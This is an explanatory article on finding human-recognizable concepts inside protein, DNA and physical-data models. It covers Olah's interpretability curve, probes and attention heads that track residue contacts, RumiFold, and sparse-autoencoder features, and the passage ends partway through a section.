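# Human-recognizable concepts found inside models trained on protein, genomic and physical data

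## The worry about non-human training data, and the models it concerns

Most of the AI systems that people use every day learned from things people made, chiefly text, pictures and computer code. Protein language models instead train on the amino acid sequences of proteins, genomic language models train on DNA, and a looser group of networks trains on measurements or simulations of physical systems. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally, have examined many of these scientific models and repeatedly found concepts that biologists and physicists had already named, such as the coiled stretches of a protein, the edges of a gene's coding parts or the angle of a planet in the sky.

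These findings bear on a worry in AI safety about models trained on non-human data. A model forms its concepts from its data. Text contains human concepts because people wrote it, and photographs show the world at a scale human eyes can resolve. But people don't perceive strings of amino acids or DNA letters, and nobody wrote them to be read. A network that predicts such data well may therefore use concepts that no human can follow. People who rely on its predictions, or who have to judge whether a more powerful system of the same kind is safe, could then examine its workings without understanding them.

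### Olah's curve

An earlier account of how concepts might become alien links the change to a model's capability, whatever its training data. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a post by the safety researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019), describes the thinking of Chris Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system as capable as people at all kinds of tasks.) The post is Hubinger's interpretation, though Olah replied that it was a "pretty accurate description". Its central graph plots how easily people can interpret a model against the model's capability.

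The curve starts high, since anyone can read the coefficients off a linear regression. It then drops because, on Olah's theory, a somewhat larger model lacks the capacity to express the concepts it needs and relies on confused ones that only roughly match them. With more capacity, the curve climbs again. Olah's example was the image classifier InceptionV1, which had clearer concepts than the older, weaker AlexNet. Olah expected the climb to continue until about human-level performance and then reverse, as models moved to concepts "still crisp but now quite alien". Hubinger attributed the final drop to the human overseer, and thought that an overseer with AI assistance might keep the curve level or even rising.

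A commenter asked where AlphaGo Zero belonged on the graph. That program learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without human games, so it is the closest example in the exchange to a model with non-human training data. Olah called any answer wild speculation, but supposed that the program had abstractions human players lack, and hoped that people could understand them with effort. On this reading, the graph's downward slope consists of concepts that would greatly help anyone who mastered them but "take more and more effort to understand", and Olah uses "alien" to describe that increasing difficulty. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim about large language models. They argue that these models may represent and use distinctions for which no adequate human concept exists, in which case extra effort would not help people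 understand them.

The evidence for the curve was thin in 2019 and came from image classifiers, which learn from photographs that people took and labelled. Daniel Filan later objected in a review of the post that such classifiers only appear to use near-human concepts, since nobody had worked out how the networks construct them. Filan also pointed out that a concept can be easy to understand but hard to recover, much as neuroscientists struggle to find familiar human concepts in the brain's wiring.

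The curve leaves a further ambiguity for models trained on non-human data, because capability and data can vary separately. A small protein model might be hard to interpret because its data led it to strange concepts, or because it sits in the early dip, where concepts are muddled. Subject matter may also affect how alien a model's concepts are. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* draws one curve for everything, whereas the essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* (2024) treats everyday and theoretical concepts differently. The essay argues that a very advanced system probably wouldn't find a better way to pick out dogs than the features people use, but that alien concepts are very likely in fundamental physics and mathematics, where human scientists keep replacing their own. Proteins, genomes and orbits are closer to the theoretical subjects than to the everyday ones.

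### Proteins, and models that fill in hidden residues

A protein is a chain of amino acids. Biologists give each of the twenty common kinds a letter, so a protein can be written as a long string of letters. A residue is one amino acid at one position in the chain. Inside the cell, most chains fold into a compact shape, which strongly affects what the protein can do, such as cut other molecules, carry oxygen or stick to a virus. The field's working rule is that sequence determines structure and structure determines function, and *Sequence-structure-function relationships in the microbial protein universe* states it in almost those words.

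Folding brings together residues that lie far apart along the chain. Two residues form a contact when they are within a threshold distance of each other in the folded protein, typically 8 ångströms (0.8 billionths of a metre), as defined in *Pre-training Co-evolutionary Protein Representation via A Pairwise Masked Language Model* (2021). Secondary structure is the local shape of a stretch of chain. The main types are helices, which wind like a spring; strands, which run nearly straight and line up side by side to form sheets; and loops, which connect the helices and strands.

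A motif is a short sequence pattern that recurs because it has a particular function. One well-known motif consists of a G, any four residues, then G, K and either S or T, and it binds the phosphate groups of the energy-carrying molecule ATP. A protein family is a set of proteins with a common ancestor. Their sequences diverge over millions of years, often until few letters match, but the fold and frequently the function stay much the same.

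A protein language model sees only the letters. Rives, Meier and colleagues (2021), in *Biological structure and function emerge from scaling unsupervised learning*, trained such models on up to 250 million sequences containing 86 billion amino acids. The method is masking. During training the software hides some of the residues in each sequence, and the network outputs, for every hidden position, a probability for each possible amino acid. EvolutionaryScale's *ESM Cambrian* compares the task to filling the gaps in "To __ or not to __". The training loss for one sequence is

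loss = Σ −log p(true residue at *i* | the sequence with its masked positions hidden),

where the sum runs over the masked positions *i*. A confident correct prediction adds almost nothing to it, and a confident wrong one adds a great deal. The same family of models has kept growing: Biohub (2026) trained its version, ESMC, on about 2.8 billion sequences. No structure, function or family label enters this training.

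### One hidden residue, worked through

Take an invented chain of fourteen residues, GTKVTVNGKVTESG. Suppose that it folds back on itself like a hairpin, with the bend at the seventh and eighth residues, so that the third and the twelfth end up side by side. The third is K (lysine), which carries a positive charge, and the twelfth is E (glutamate), which carries a negative one. They attract each other and help to hold the hairpin closed. Now hide the twelfth:

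GTKVTVNGKVT_SG

Suppose too that the training data contain many relatives of this chain, identical except at these two positions, in the following proportions.

| Position 3 | Position 12 | Share of relatives |
|---|---|---|
| K | E | 45% |
| E | K | 45% |
| K | K | 5% |
| E | E | 5% |

In the second row, both residues have changed but still attract each other. In the last two rows, the residues have like charges, which weakens the hairpin, so few such chains persist.

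The residues next to the gap, T and S, never vary in this family, so they don't help a network predict the hidden residue. Half of the relatives have E at position 12 and half have K, so the best prediction from the neighbours alone is 50% for each. A network that also used position 3 would do better, because nine in ten relatives with K at position 3 have E at position 12. When position 3 is K, its best prediction is therefore 90% for E. Averaged over the whole family, using position 3 lowers the loss per hidden residue from 0.69 to 0.33 (with natural logarithms). Training adjusts the network's weights to lower this loss, so it favours weights that carry information across the eight positions between the two residues.

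Rives and colleagues express the loss as the number of equally likely options a model is in effect choosing among. For the invented family, that number is 2 without position 3 and about 1.4 with it. On real sequences from protein groups kept out of training, random choice would score 25 (their alphabet includes some rare symbols), the best model built from counts of short runs of residues scored 17.2, and their best large network scored 8.5. Some of that gain may come from richer local patterns, but a large network can also use distant residues, which a model limited to short runs cannot.

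When both residues are masked at once, the standard objective scores each position separately, so the best available prediction is again 50:50 at each. This treats all four combinations in the table as equally likely, although two of them cover 90% of cases. *Pre-training Co-evolutionary Protein Representation via A Pairwise Masked Language Model* addresses this weakness by training a network to predict pairs of masked residues jointly.

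The loss contains no term for distance. In the invented family, a model could lower the loss just as far by storing a list of which positions vary together as by representing the hairpin. Rives and colleagues give a reason to expect more than a list. Structure is a hidden variable behind the sequences, and the same structural elements recur across very many proteins, so a network could in principle compress its task by representing each element once. Shared ancestry could also produce the same statistics. If one ancient protein had K and E at the two positions and another had E and K, their descendants would inherit the pairing whether or not the residues ever touched.

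### DNA and physical systems

DNA is a string of four chemical units called bases or nucleotides, written A, C, G and T. Stanford University (2025) compares the human genome to a book 3 billion letters long in which the genes are the words. Three bases in a row, called a codon, specify one amino acid of a protein. In animals, plants and fungi, a gene's coding sequence is usually split up. The cell keeps some stretches of the gene, called exons, in the finished RNA message and cuts out the stretches between them, called introns. Large parts of the genome code for no protein, and some of these contain short motifs where other molecules attach and raise or lower the activity of genes.

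People cannot distinguish DNA that works in an organism from a random string of the four letters at a glance, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Poetry Fan Who Taught an LLM to Read and Write DNA* (2025).

Genomic language models learn by reconstructing DNA sequences. Evo 2, described by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, predicts the next base from the bases before it. Its larger version has 40 billion adjustable parameters, was trained on 9.3 trillion bases from all domains of life, and can process up to a million bases at a time. The training sequences had no annotations, the labels that people or databases add to mark where a gene or an exon begins. However, the team gave extra weight to stretches around genes in the first phase of training, so the human concept of a gene still influenced which data the model was trained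 on most.

Models of physical systems are more varied. In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) use the term "world model" for a network that learns from observations to forecast the future states of an environment. Such a network might predict a planet's next position from its past positions. Other models might take the state of a simulated fluid or readings from an instrument as input. *Physics Steering* (2025) calls it an open question whether simulation models form representations that match physical laws or rely on superficial patterns in the data.

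Such data are non-human to varying degrees. A table of planetary positions is already a human product, because somebody decided to record positions and chose a coordinate system. Particle physicists likewise reduce their detector data to manageable summaries before studying them. *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026) describes a hypothetical model that takes in the data without those reductions, and suggests that scientific models "encode, in some fashion, a theory" of what they learned from. The worry is strongest for a model like this, because fewer human choices have shaped its data.

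### Activations and mixed neurons

A neural network turns its input into numbers and transforms them in a series of layers. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee, 2026) examines ESM-2 8M, a small protein model with six layers. Each layer computes 320 numbers per residue, so the fourteen-residue hairpin would yield 26,880 activations across all six. Researchers often call each of the 320 slots a neuron.

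A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, say the end of a helix and a site that binds zinc, which makes it harder to interpret. Interpretability researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. One explanation is that the network has too few neurons to give each feature its own. Pierucci and colleagues describe work by Elhage and others on toy networks, which found that a network can store more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. This is called superposition.

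An example with two neurons and three concepts shows how this works. The two activations are coordinates on a plane, and each concept is an arrow of length 1. The arrows are 120 degrees apart, with the first along the first neuron's axis. The first concept then raises the first neuron's activation by 1, and each of the other two lowers it by a half. Because the second and third concepts affect the first neuron equally, both neurons are needed to tell them apart, and this works as long as only one concept occurs at a time. If two occur at once, their arrows partly cancel and each registers at half strength, which is tolerable when the concepts are rare.

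Neurons that respond to more than one concept can make a model look stranger than it is. For example, a neuron that fires for both helix ends and zinc sites matches no single biological concept, even though biologists recognize both features. Researchers therefore tend to look for directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons. They find them with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a labelled property from the activations, or with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a large dictionary of candidate directions.

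### Present, used, the same concept

A recovered concept is one that scientists had already defined independently of the model and that corresponds to something inside it. For example, scientists defined a contact by a distance in a folded structure. The concept also must not be supplied in the input. "Residue" does not qualify, because the people who built protein models gave them the amino-acid alphabet. Finally, the match must depend on learning. Networks with random weights can produce useful features without any training, so Rives and colleagues compared their networks before and after training.

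When researchers report that a protein model "has learned contacts", they may be claiming only that its activations contain enough information for a trained probe to identify which pairs of residues touch. This claim means little if the probe can be arbitrarily complex, since the activations carry most of the sequence and the sequence largely determines the fold. It means more when the probe is too simple to work out the fold by itself.

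Finding information in a model doesn't show that the model uses it, because a network may contain a pattern that none of its later steps draws on. Testing for use requires changing the input or the activations and checking how the output responds. Setlur and colleagues, for instance, deleted features associated with particular local shapes of the protein chain and found that the contacts predicted from ESM-2 shifted in the direction those shapes would suggest.

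The claim that the model has the concept as scientists do requires much more. Structural biologists use "contact" to mean that two residues are close together in space. The concept applies even to a newly designed protein with no relatives, and it explains why a change at one residue can sometimes repair damage at the other. A network might instead track which positions vary together. That quantity would agree with contacts in most natural families, pass a probe test and affect the output when altered, but it would wrongly indicate a contact where shared ancestry had produced the pairing. Pierucci and colleagues make the general point that investigators can locate a representation, manipulate it and measure its effects on behaviour without being able to say what it means.

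Accurate prediction alone does not settle any of these claims. Posner and colleagues cite experiments by Vafa and others in which networks forecast planetary orbits well, but probing found no sign of Newtonian mechanics in them.

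## Reading residue contacts and secondary structure out of protein models

The most direct way to look for a human concept inside a network is to start from labels. Structural biologists have determined the shapes of many thousands of proteins, so researchers can label each residue in these proteins as helix, strand or loop, and each pair of residues as touching or not. They then test whether a probe can predict those labels from a protein language model's activations.

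### Linear probes

Rives and colleagues applied this test to their ESM models. For secondary structure, they used a logistic regression probe. It computes a weighted sum of a residue's activations for each of eight classes, which subdivide helix, strand and loop, and picks the class with the highest sum. The weights are learned. A contact involves two residues, so the contact probe applies one set of learned weights to the first residue's activations and another to the second's, then scores the pair by the dot product of the two results.

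The labels came from 15,297 structures in SCOPe, a database that groups proteins by family, by superfamily (more distant relatives) and by fold (the same overall arrangement, whether or not the proteins are known to be related). In the hardest version of the test, no test protein shared a fold with any protein in the probe's training set.

For secondary structure, the score is the share of residues that the probe labels correctly. For contacts, researchers instead measure precision on the top-ranked pairs, because so few pairs touch that a probe labeling every pair "no contact" would nearly always be right. For a protein of length L, they rank all pairs of residues at least 24 positions apart, keep the top L and calculate the share that touch.

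| Source of the probe's input | Secondary structure, accuracy | Long-range contacts, precision |
|---|---|---|
| 34-layer network before training | 41.3% | 8.4% |
| The same design after training | 68.9% | 35.3% |
| ESM-1b, a better-tuned successor | 70.6% | 42.8% |
| Statistics of aligned relatives, no language model | 48.0% | 32.6% |

The first two rows share an architecture, so the difference between them comes from training on sequences. The last row shows the older approach, in which a program lines up a protein's known relatives and looks for patterns in the columns. A linear probe on ESM-1b beat this older approach on both measures.

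Secondary structure accuracy was nearly the same for test proteins from new families within familiar folds (71.1%) and for those from new folds (70.6%). Contact precision fell from 49.2% to 42.8%, so that probe's success depended partly on familiar folds. The split restricts only the probe's training data, so the language model's unlabelled training sequences may have included relatives of the test proteins.

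### Attention heads that follow contacts

The ESM models are transformers, networks that move information between positions by a mechanism called attention. Each layer has several attention heads. For every pair of residues *i* and *j*, a head computes a weight that sets how much residue *j* contributes to the next activations of residue *i*. For each *i*, the weights over all *j* add up to 1. In a chain of L residues, each head's weights form an L × L table called the attention map. A contact map is also an L × L table, with a 1 wherever two residues touch, so the two are easy to compare.

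Vig, Madani and colleagues (2020), in *BERTology Meets Biology*, made this comparison for five protein transformers. They took 5,000 proteins with known structures, kept only the attention weights above 0.3, and calculated for each head

share on contacts = (strong weights that link two touching residues) / (all strong weights).

Only contacts between residues at least six positions apart were counted, and these made up 1.3% of all pairs. The best head in each model scored far higher, from 44.5% in the weakest model to 63.2% in ProtBert-BFD, which was trained on the most sequences (2.1 billion).

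With hundreds of attention heads to choose from, the best one might score well by luck. The team therefore adjusted its significance tests for the number of heads and shuffled each head's attention weights to see what chance would produce. It had first tried networks with random parameters as a baseline, but their attention weights never exceeded 0.3.

Some heads instead attended to binding sites, the functional residues where a protein attaches to other molecules. These sites made up 4.8% of positions, but 22 heads in the model ProtAlbert directed more than half of their strong attention to them. The result varied between models, and the best head in ProtXLNet directed only 15.1% of its strong attention to binding sites.

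One head in the model TapeBert shows how such a match can mislead. It directed 64% of its strong attention to residues that the cell chemically modifies after building the chain, which make up 0.8% of positions, and 49% to binding sites. But it also directed 83% to cysteine, an amino acid that makes up 1.3% of residues. Cysteines often bind metals or link to each other, so a head that only detected the letter C in the input could score well on both functional labels without having learned any biology.

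Vig and colleagues found evidence that attention reflects more than amino acid identity. They measured how similarly the heads treated each pair of amino acids and compared the result with BLOSUM62, a standard table of how readily one amino acid replaces another in evolution. The correlation was 0.73 in TapeBert and about zero after shuffling.

Even the best contact head placed more than a third of its strong weights on pairs that don't count as contacts. *BERTology Meets Biology* raises the possibility that the models learned a different or more nuanced notion of how amino acids interact. The weights on non-contact pairs could also be noise, and comparing them with contact labels can't distinguish between the two explanations.

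### From attention maps to a contact map

*Transformer Protein Language Models Are Unsupervised Structure Learners* (Rao, Meier and colleagues, 2020) combined all 660 heads of ESM-1b (33 layers with 20 heads each) into one contact prediction, so no single head has to capture every contact. The method has four steps, which an invented example with one head and five residues illustrates. The residues are at positions 10, 40, 70, 100 and 130, so every pair counts as long-range. Two pairs are in contact, 40 with 130 and 70 with 100. The example omits the rest of the chain and uses small whole numbers in place of real attention weights.

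Contact has no direction, so the first step makes the map symmetric. The attention weight from residue 40 to residue 130 might be 5, but only 2 in the other direction. Adding the two gives 7 for the pair. Suppose that doing this for every pair gives the following map.

| | 10 | 40 | 70 | 100 | 130 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10** | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 32 |
| **40** | 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 17 |
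| **70** | 8 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 17 |
| **100** | 8 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 17 |
| **130** | 8 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 17 |

Residue 10 touches no other residue, but it has a high weight with all of them. Ranking the pairs by raw weight would put its four pairs ahead of both real contacts.

The second step, the average product correction, removes this kind of background. For a symmetric map *F*, the corrected value is

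F′(i, j) = F(i, j) − F(i) · F(j) / F,

where F(i) is the sum of row *i*, F(j) the sum of column *j*, and F alone the sum of the whole table, here 100. The subtracted term is the weight one would expect for the pair if each residue simply spread its total evenly according to the other residues' totals. For 10 and 40 the result is 8 − (32 × 17)/100 = 2.56. For 40 and 130 it is 7 − (17 × 17)/100 = 4.11, and 70 with 100 gets the same. The remaining pairs fall to 1 − 2.89 = −1.89. The two real contacts now rank first.

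Biologists developed this correction for alignments of related proteins, where some positions seem linked to all the others because they vary a lot or because the proteins share ancestors. The procedure therefore includes some human knowledge of what tends to obscure a contact.

In the third step, a logistic regression turns the corrected values into a probability:

p(contact) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β₀ − Σ βₕ · F′ₕ(i, j))),

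where the sum runs over all heads *h*. With one head, β₀ = −3 and β₁ = 1, the real contacts in the example get a probability of 0.75, the pairs with residue 10 get 0.39 and the others less than 0.01. The real version has 661 adjustable numbers, one for each head plus β₀. Its training includes a penalty on large weights that pushes many of them to exactly zero, and 102 of the 660 heads remained in use. The language model itself doesn't change.

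The last step is to compute the precision score described above. In the toy example, the top two pairs are both contacts, so their precision is 100%. The top five would have to include three pairs with residue 10, which aren't contacts, so their precision is 40%. Similarly, a real protein with fewer than L long-range contacts can't reach 100% on its top L pairs.

Rao and colleagues fitted the regression on 20 proteins and tested it on 14,842 others. ESM-1b's long-range precision was 41.1%. Gremlin, a leading program that infers contacts from alignments of related proteins, scored 39.3% with carefully assembled alignments and 31.3% when limited to the sequences ESM-1b was trained on. ESM-1b was more precise than the stronger version of Gremlin on only 55% of the proteins.

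Several variations tested how much the regression contributed. The best head alone reached 29.3% precision without any fitted weights, and a plain average of the ten best reached 38.5%. With one training protein instead of 20, the regression averaged 35.6%, though this depended heavily on which protein was used. When trained on Gremlin's top predictions instead of known structures, it still reached 39.9%. The contacts evidently came from the language model, and the regression mostly selected the right heads.

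The same attention maps also contain information about secondary structure. A second regression used the attention weights between each residue and its neighbours up to five positions away. After training on 100 proteins, it correctly assigned 79.3% of residues in a standard test set to one of three secondary structure classes.

In one protein, some contacts predicted with high confidence were counted as errors because the labels covered only contacts within a single chain. That protein works as a pair of identical chains, and the predicted residues touch across the two. In CTCF, a protein built from repeated units, the method predicted a band of false contacts about 30 positions apart. Gremlin, which predicts contacts from positions that vary together, made the same error. This suggests that the attention maps follow a related statistic rather than closeness in space.

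### When the probe learns the task

These results would mean little if the probe had worked out the structure by itself, as a complex probe with enough labelled examples could.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, showed how serious this can be for language. They probed ELMo, an English language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. For comparison, they built a control task that gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word appears. Because the tags are random, a probe can succeed only by memorizing each word's tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control task.

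| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes perform almost equally on the real task. But the large probe could memorize almost any labelling, so its 97.3% score is little evidence about ELMo. Simple probes are more informative because they can memorize less.

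Researchers still use such controls. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), networks tracked whether a count was odd or even. Control probes averaged 49.8% to 50.2% accuracy, about chance, while the real probes exceeded 99.9%. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) also uses a control, shuffling the real labels among states at the same position in a text so that position alone can't explain a probe's success. A similar design would suit protein contacts, because residues near each other in the chain touch more often than distant ones.

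*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that success on random labels can come only from the probe, since the activations may already contain the information the task requires. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly the labels can be encoded with a probe, which accounts for effort as well as accuracy.

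The criticism matters for proteins because the closest thing to a word is an amino acid, and only twenty are common. If each amino acid got a random label, even a linear probe could memorize all twenty labels, because the activations usually preserve which amino acid is present. Even a good probe would then have a high control score and low selectivity.

The untrained network is a more useful comparison here. Besides their linear probes, Rives and colleagues trained deep networks to predict structure from the activations. On the untrained model, their deep network for secondary structure reached 56.8%, compared with 41.3% for the linear probe. On ESM-1b it reached 71.6%, about one point more than the linear probe. The test proteins differed, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the objection. A strong probe adds a lot when a linear probe can read little structure from the activations,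 and almost nothing when a linear probe already suffices. If they had tested only with the deep network, the gain from language-model training would have looked about half as large.

### RumiFold, a text model adapted to fold proteins

*RumiFold* (Lu, Bau and Jin, 2026) describes a newer system that allows a different test of where structural information is easy to find. It adapts the chat model Qwen3-8B to predict protein structures. The protein language model ESM-C, whose weights stay fixed, first turns each residue into a list of 2,560 numbers. A learned layer then converts these to the format of Qwen's word embeddings. Qwen's original weights also stay fixed, and training adjusts Qwen only through small added matrices called adapters, which have about 700 million parameters in total.

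RumiFold processes a protein twice, feeding the result of the first pass into the second. A linear layer then converts each residue's final activations into a position and an orientation in space. In a third pass, the model answers questions in ordinary language and can attend to the information it stored about each residue during folding. On FoldBench, a set of 334 single-chain proteins, its structures scored 0.840 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. SimpleFold, a dedicated folding model with a similar number of trained parameters, scored 0.832.

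Unlike ESM-1b, RumiFold was trained directly on known and predicted structures, so it is unsurprising that it represents residue contacts. The interesting question is how a text model came to represent them.

Lu and colleagues scored each of Qwen's 1,152 attention heads by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen contact gets more attention than a randomly chosen non-contact. Guessing gives 0.5. In a variant trained only to fold, 39 heads scored above 0.85. With the adapters switched off and the same protein inputs, no head scored above 0.67, so the adapters had created the contact heads.

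The adapters made contact-tracking heads largely by reusing existing attention heads. The team compared eight versions of the model, three of them trained separately from the rest, and ten heads tracked contacts in all eight. In the original Qwen, seven of these ten attend from a word or word fragment to an earlier copy of it, compared with 0.4 expected by chance. Finding an earlier copy and finding a contact partner both require linking two distant positions, which may be why the adapters could repurpose these heads.

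Zeroing the heads' output showed that folding depends on them. The team measured accuracy with lDDT, which compares local distances in the predicted and real structures and runs from 0 to 1. Zeroing the four best contact heads lowered the folding-only variant's score from 0.836 to 0.677, while zeroing four random heads left it at 0.832 on average. The full RumiFold's score fell further, from 0.826 to 0.444. But when the team zeroed 32 or more heads, removing those with the lowest contact scores did at least as much damage as removing those with the highest, so many heads evidently help with folding in ways that the contact label doesn't describe.

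The model also uses the seven reused heads when it answers questions. The team zeroed them only while the model processed a question, after it had finished folding. The average error in the distances it gave rose from 2.6 to 6.6 ångströms, while zeroing seven random heads had no effect. The damage was specific to geometry, since the model could still name the amino acid at a given position 96% of the time.

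### The same features, two readers

In a separate experiment, the team trained two question-answering models on the same questions for the same number of steps. Both combined Qwen3-8B with ESM-C features. In one, an earlier folding version of the model processed the protein first. In the other, Qwen received the plain ESM-C features without having learned to fold. The table shows the share of exactly correct answers on new proteins.

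| Question | Plain ESM-C features | After folding |
|---|---|---|
| Secondary structure of a residue | 0.805 | 0.816 |
| Exposure of a residue to water | 0.833 | 0.844 |
| Buried residues in a helix | 0.661 | 0.550 |
| Whether two distant residues touch | 0.722 | 0.888 |
| Which residues touch a given one | 0.079 | 0.527 |
| Distance between two residues | 0.290 | 0.704 |

Secondary structure was equally accessible to both, but distances were not, and the gap was widest when the task required picking out particular residues from the whole fold. The third row shows that learning to fold didn't help with everything.

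ESM-C may still encode this geometry. Lu and colleagues write that its features contain a great deal of structural information, which the language model didn't learn to extract in the training it had. Rao and colleagues found a similar limit with ESM-1b. On 15 difficult proteins, a probe on the last layer's activations reached a contact precision of 11.2% after training on 20 structures and 20.1% after training on 14,257. Their regression on the attention maps needed only 20 structures to reach 18.6%. Both the activations and the attention maps contained contact information, but it was much easier to extract from the attention maps.

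A probing result therefore depends on the probe as well as the model. When a simple probe succeeds, the information is present in a form that the probe can use with the training it had. When a probe fails, the concept may be missing, or it may be stored somewhere else or in a form the probe can't use, so a failure to find familiar concepts is weak evidence that a model's concepts are alien. Success doesn't show what else the network represents, because a search that starts with the label "contact" can only find contacts.

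## Features found without labels in protein models

Researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) without biological labels, whereas probing starts from them. An SAE breaks a model's activations down into thousands of features, which researchers then compare with annotations. Because this comparison comes after training, the labels did not shape the features that match known concepts. The method also finds features that match no annotation, which a search for contacts or helices would miss.

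### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network that takes in the activations of another model, whose weights stay fixed. With protein models it usually works on one residue at a time. Its encoder converts the residue's activations, a list of numbers *x*, into a much longer list of feature values *h*. Its decoder then tries to rebuild *x* from *h*:

h = ReLU(E·x + b₁)

x̂ = D·h + b₂

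*E* and *D* are tables of learned weights, b₁ and b₂ are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each column of *D* is a direction in the space of activations. The decoder multiplies every direction by its feature value and adds up the results, so the columns form a dictionary from which the SAE assembles each pattern of activations. Training adjusts all these numbers to lower

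loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ hⱼ.

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the original and rebuilt activations. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the feature values multiplied by a constant λ that researchers choose. This penalty pushes most features to zero on any given residue. Researchers usually fix the length of the directions, since training could otherwise lower the penalty just by shrinking the feature values and lengthening the directions to compensate.

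The earlier example of two neurons and three concepts shows what the penalty does. The concepts are arrows of length 1, set 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), rounded to two decimals. Suppose the dictionary consists of these arrows, the encoder uses them as its weights, and the offsets are zero. When only the second concept is present, at strength 2, the activations are (−1, 1.73). The encoder takes their dot product with each arrow and gets −1, 2 and −1. ReLU turns this into (0, 2, 0), and the decoder rebuilds the activations perfectly.

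The feature values (1, 3, 1) would rebuild them just as well, because the three arrows cancel out when added in equal amounts. Reconstruction error alone can't distinguish the two descriptions. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.2 for (0, 2, 0) and 0.5 for (1, 3, 1), so training favours the description with a single active concept. It also favours this dictionary over one made from the neurons' axes, which would need two active features, with values of 1 and 1.73, and have a penalty of 0.27.

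The SAE reconstructs activations less accurately when concepts occur together. If the first two concepts both have strength 1, the encoder gives each a value of 0.5, and the decoder recovers only half of the original activations, which gives a squared error of 0.25.

A common variant, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and trains on reconstruction error alone. After the encoder's multiplication, it keeps the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero. In the overlapping case, *k* = 2 would keep both concepts, while *k* = 1 would discard one and raise the squared error to 0.75. TopK lets researchers set the number of active features directly. It also avoids the shrinking of feature values that the penalty causes. In the first case above, the penalty gives a value of 1.95 a slightly lower total loss than the correct value of 2.

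### Comparing features with annotations

Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, applied the penalty version to the small model ESM-2 8M. They trained on five million protein sequences and expanded each layer's 320 activations into 10,240 features. Their annotations, taken from the expert-reviewed protein database Swiss-Prot, covered 433 concepts, ranging from single chemically modified residues to domains, which are larger parts of a protein that fold or function as a unit.

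To compare a feature with a concept, they turned the feature into a yes-or-no detector by setting a threshold on its value, choosing whichever of five thresholds worked best. They scored the detector with F1, a standard measure that combines two others:

precision = (labelled residues that switch the feature on) / (all residues that switch it on)

recall = (labelled residues that switch the feature on) / (all labelled residues)

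F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if precision and recall are both high. The usual definition of recall was a problem because many features are much narrower than the annotations. For example, one feature activates at two positions in tyrosine recombinases, enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. It never activated outside the labelled domain in the 45 such enzymes in the test set. But the label covers the whole domain, about 180 residues on average judging from the scores, so the feature missed nearly all of those residues.

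Simon and Zou therefore calculated recall by domain, counting a domain as found if the feature activates anywhere inside it. They still calculated precision by residue.

| Tyrosine recombinase feature | Recall by residue | Recall by domain |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Recall | 0.011 | 1.0 |
| F1 | 0.02 | 1.0 |

The adjusted score is fairer to narrow features, but it also makes a match easier to achieve. An F1 of 1.0 shows that the feature reliably picks out tyrosine recombinases, but it responds to only two of the domain's residues, so the score isn't evidence that the feature represents the whole domain.

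A feature counted as matching a concept if its F1 score was above 0.5 in each of two sets of 25,000 proteins. Simon and Zou applied the same test to the model's original neurons.

| Per layer of ESM-2 8M | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 320 | 10,240 |
| Candidates matching a concept (highest count) | 46 | 2,548 |
| Different concepts matched (highest count) | 15 | 143 |

The SAE produced about 55 times as many matches, covering nearly ten times as many different concepts. It would probably have produced more matches anyway because it had 32 times as many candidates, but the matches increased by more than that. This fits the idea of superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons. When the researchers shuffled the model's weights before training the SAE, the matches to biological concepts disappeared.

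Simon and Zou used Swiss-Prot annotations to choose which SAEs to analyse, though not to train them. For each layer, they trained 20 SAEs with different settings and kept the one whose best features agreed most closely with the annotations on a sample of proteins. An SAE chosen only for accurate reconstruction might have matched fewer concepts.

*InterPLM* later appeared in *Nature Methods*. The abstract of its revised preprint adds that the 650-million-parameter version of ESM-2 captures substantially more interpretable concepts than the 8-million-parameter one. This fits the rise after the early dip in Olah's curve, but it is little evidence about the later decline.

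A high F1 score also doesn't show that the model uses the feature. *Structure, Not Sequence* (2026), which applies SAEs to the structure-prediction model ESMFold, makes this point about selective features in general. Simon and Zou tested whether the model uses its features in only one simple case, by changing features that track regularly repeated glycines and observing the effect on predicted residues.

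### Features narrower than the labels

Up to 2,548 features matched up to 143 concepts, or roughly 18 features per matched concept. Some may be near-duplicates, but the ones Simon and Zou studied in detail divide a concept into parts or subtypes. They grouped features with similar dictionary directions and looked at where the features in each group activated.

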